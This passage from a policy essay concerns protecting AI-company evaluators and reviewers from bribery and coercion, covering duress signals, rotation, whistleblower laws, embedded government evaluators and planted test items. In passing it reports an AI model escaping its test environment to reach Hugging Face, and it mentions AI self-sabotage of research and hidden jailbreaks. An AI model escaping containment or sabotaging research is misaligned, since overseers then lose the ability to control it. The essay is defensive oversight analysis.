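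P(signal, given a recheck) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

The attacker would probably be wrong to blame the reviewer. For releases, a fixed one-day wait would give colleagues time to act without singling anyone out.

Staff should also have a duty to report bribes and threats. Since 2017, a US directive has required people with security clearances to report attempts to exploit, blackmail or coerce them. A duty makes reporting easier because people can tell whoever approached them that they have no choice. It works only if reporting is safe. The BBC sensibly cut its correspondent off from its systems after a gang approached him, but a freelance red-teamer treated the same way might lose a month's income. The company should keep paying people while it investigates. It should also accept late reports, since someone who has already taken a small gift may otherwise feel trapped.

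Paid legal and security help can make a threat less frightening. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance of harm worth $2 million lowered the permanent employee's price from $150,000 to $50,000. If guards and a quick move to a hotel halved that chance, the price would rise to $100,000. The lawyer should work for the employee, not the company, because the pressure may come from the company.

Deputies and rotation limit how long one person is worth pressuring. In a laboratory experiment published in 2004, the economist Klaus Abbink found that randomly changing which official dealt with which briber reduced both bribes and bad decisions. American bank regulators have long advised that employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks away each year, because many frauds need constant attention from the person running them. An AI company can easily copy the bank rule, as long as the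 deputy actually decides cases during those weeks. Rotation is harder in virology, where it may only move the same few people around.

### Rules that protect the weights but not the judgements

Companies' published security rules deal mainly with stolen or altered models. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

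For weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and it reasoned that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For models that could automate junior research, it worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

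This argument is reasonable for theft, but it doesn't apply to judgements. A red-teamer who hides a jailbreak leaves the model open to every user who finds that jailbreak, which is the outcome Anthropic considered more likely. One such person is enough, so the small number of capable insiders isn't reassuring.

Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for the industry go much further. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that no malicious employee, even the chief executive or one of the most privileged engineers, could get much help from its models in causing a catastrophe. The argument must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for secret changes to the models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

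At that stage, the company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by staff. Such logs could show that someone had altered a test script, but would be much less likely to show that a virologist had avoided a question or that an officer had approved a weak report under threat.

Banerjee and Aarne separate confidentiality, which means keeping the weights secret, from integrity, which means keeping the system free of secret or unauthorised changes. A bribed evaluator can corrupt a release decision without violating either. The weights stay secret and nobody tampers with the system, but the company relies on a false finding when it decides to release the model.

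Some security methods can still be adapted. In 2024 Anthropic planned to install fake model weights to catch intruders, simulate attacks by insiders, and run a programme that encourages staff to report risks. Hiding a deliberately bad test result among real ones would work in roughly the same way as the fake weights, by catching reviewers who approve it.

### When monitoring becomes the problem

The main objections to vetting and monitoring are that good people may leave and that managers may use the records against critics. Both are plausible. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring at work was associated with slightly more stress and no better performance, though it did not examine whether monitoring catches bribed employees. A specialist with other offers might well choose an employer that monitors less.

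False alarms make this worse. Suppose 500 people hold sensitive posts and one has taken a bribe. A monitoring system that flags 90 per cent of compromised people and 5 per cent of honest ones will flag about 26 people, about 25 of them honest. It may flag honest critics more often than other honest staff, because someone preparing a complaint, like someone who has taken a bribe, opens unusual files and talks to outsiders.

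A flag should therefore lead first to a review of the decision, not an investigation of the person. If the decision was sound, the matter can usually end there. The company should also need two people's agreement to open an individual's records, and one of the two should be outside that individual's management line. A board committee should hear of every investigation into someone who has recently raised a safety concern. These rules would slow some genuine investigations, but they would make it harder for a manager to search for an excuse to dismiss a critic.

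The people who read the monitoring logs ultimately work for the chief executive, so the results of monitoring the chief executive have to reach the board without passing through management.

### Legal protection for people who speak up

Criminal law already forbids outsiders from bribing or threatening reviewers in many situations. Whistleblower law mostly protects people from their own employer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic now promises that its agreements with employees, former employees and job candidates will not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly, but the promise does not mention contractors.

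Most American whistleblower laws covering private companies protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, but a dangerous AI model might not break any law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee warning the government that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment, as it later did when it reached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

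The table compares the main rules. The two American bills were still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues described them.

| Law or bill | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, meaning over 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and breaches of the law itself |
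| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, self-employed contractors and subcontractors' staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and breaches of law |
| Amendment to the US defence bill | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the bill above |

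SB 53 would cover a staff virologist at Larch's company but not an annotator employed by a vendor. Its high threshold is also awkward for evaluators, who often have to report a suspicion before anyone can estimate how many people might die. The American bills use a lower threshold and require only a reasonable belief. The EU rules cover the most kinds of worker, but the person reporting must reasonably believe that the company has breached the Act. That condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

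All of these laws protect outside evaluators poorly. An AI company can't fire a METR researcher, who works for METR, but it can refuse access next time. That may hurt just as much, and a law designed to restore someone's job or pay offers little remedy for it. Evaluators need contracts that guarantee access for a fixed period and let them publish their disagreements.

Even a good law against retaliation may be hard to use. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in that position can prove retaliation.

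### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would add a different kind of check. Three members of the House released a draft of the bill on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Its Republican sponsor says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could then block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

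Government testing of a model before the company uses it internally would fill a gap, because the public cannot find flaws in a model it never sees. The government evaluator would also give the company's own specialist an independent colleague. But the company might then cut its own testing, and if it dismissed its specialist, the evaluator would become the new chokepoint.

An embedded evaluator would also be unusually exposed. Company staff would know the evaluator's name, control the office and the test systems, and perhaps be able to offer a well-paid job later. Hashim and colleagues do not say how many evaluators each company would get or how long they would stay. The US nuclear regulator has traditionally placed at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant and limited their stays to about seven years. The same approach makes sense at AI companies, but with much shorter stays.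 A waiting period before evaluators can join the company they tested would also help, although it might put off good candidates.

Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Until the evaluators started work, the Secretary would have to rely on evidence from the companies and anyone willing to speak up.

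Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would use independent verification organisations instead. So would a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The payment rule would still let a company hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, as Gujarat's plants could under the old system. The 72-hour duty is more useful, because an evaluator who must report dangers has less freedom to win business by staying silent.

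The White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors, so several companies may hire the same few specialists.

### Testing the redesign

Before changing anyone's job, a company can test its new design on paper. It can run a finished case through the design several times, each time assuming that a different role gives the most damaging answer.

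In the ten-person biology review, this test would expose a problem with requiring two managers to agree on every panel member. The rule protects against false passes, but either manager can now prevent the panel from meeting by rejecting every candidate. Choosing members at random from the qualified reviewers after a week's deadlock would solve this.

The next test is to plant items the company knows are bad. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in 2005 that people searching images for a particular kind of object missed 7 per cent of those objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Dangerous users also account for one in a hundred of Larch's misuse alerts, so planted alerts might keep the reviewer attentive as well as measure performance.

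A useful test needs many planted items. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such items, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Catching 60 out of 60 lowers that limit to 5 per cent. Planted items also can't rule out bribery, since a bribed reviewer can still catch them all. The company must hide the list of planted items from the reviewers and remove the items before they lead to a real ban or a call to the police.

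In a more realistic test, agreed in advance, a volunteer reviewer deliberately passes a planted flaw and says nothing while the rest of the team works as usual. Two people outside the team know about the exercise, hold a signed record that protects the volunteer, and stop the process before anything reaches users. They note who caught the flaw, how long it took and what evidence that person used. In other rounds, the volunteer can raise a false alarm or use the duress signal.

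Passing one exercise is weak evidence that a design works, because a design that catches only half of such failures would pass half the time. It would pass five in a row only 3 per cent of the time. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private specialists try to poison their models. Adding a reviewer who fails silently would make those exercises test human judgement too.

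Finally, the company should count how often second reviewers overrule first ones. Planted errors make a low count easier to interpret. If ten get past the first reviewer and the second catches only two, the second review isn't working.

These results should not affect pay or lead to dismissal. Otherwise reviewers will concentrate on spotting the tests, and nobody will volunteer for a test they might fail.

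### Fake bribes

Some police forces test officers by giving them a staged chance to steal or take a bribe. At an AI company, secretly offering staff money would be very different from planting a test result, because it may lead someone to do wrong who would never have met a real briber, especially someone in debt. Managers could also use the offers to get rid of critics by choosing whom to tempt. With only a handful of specialists, the company would learn little from the results and could lose people it cannot replace.

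Secret tests could also make real approaches more dangerous, because a reviewer who receives a threat and assumes it comes from the security department may not call for help.

A defensible version would test whether people report a bribe offer, not whether they accept it. Volunteers would agree to receive a fake offer within the next six months, and someone outside management would choose the date. The company would never use threats, contact relatives or exploit a known hardship, and it would explain the exercise to the volunteer the same day. If a volunteer didn't report the offer, the company would first examine the reporting channel. If the company has real evidence that an employee is taking bribes, it should go to the police instead of staging its own trap.
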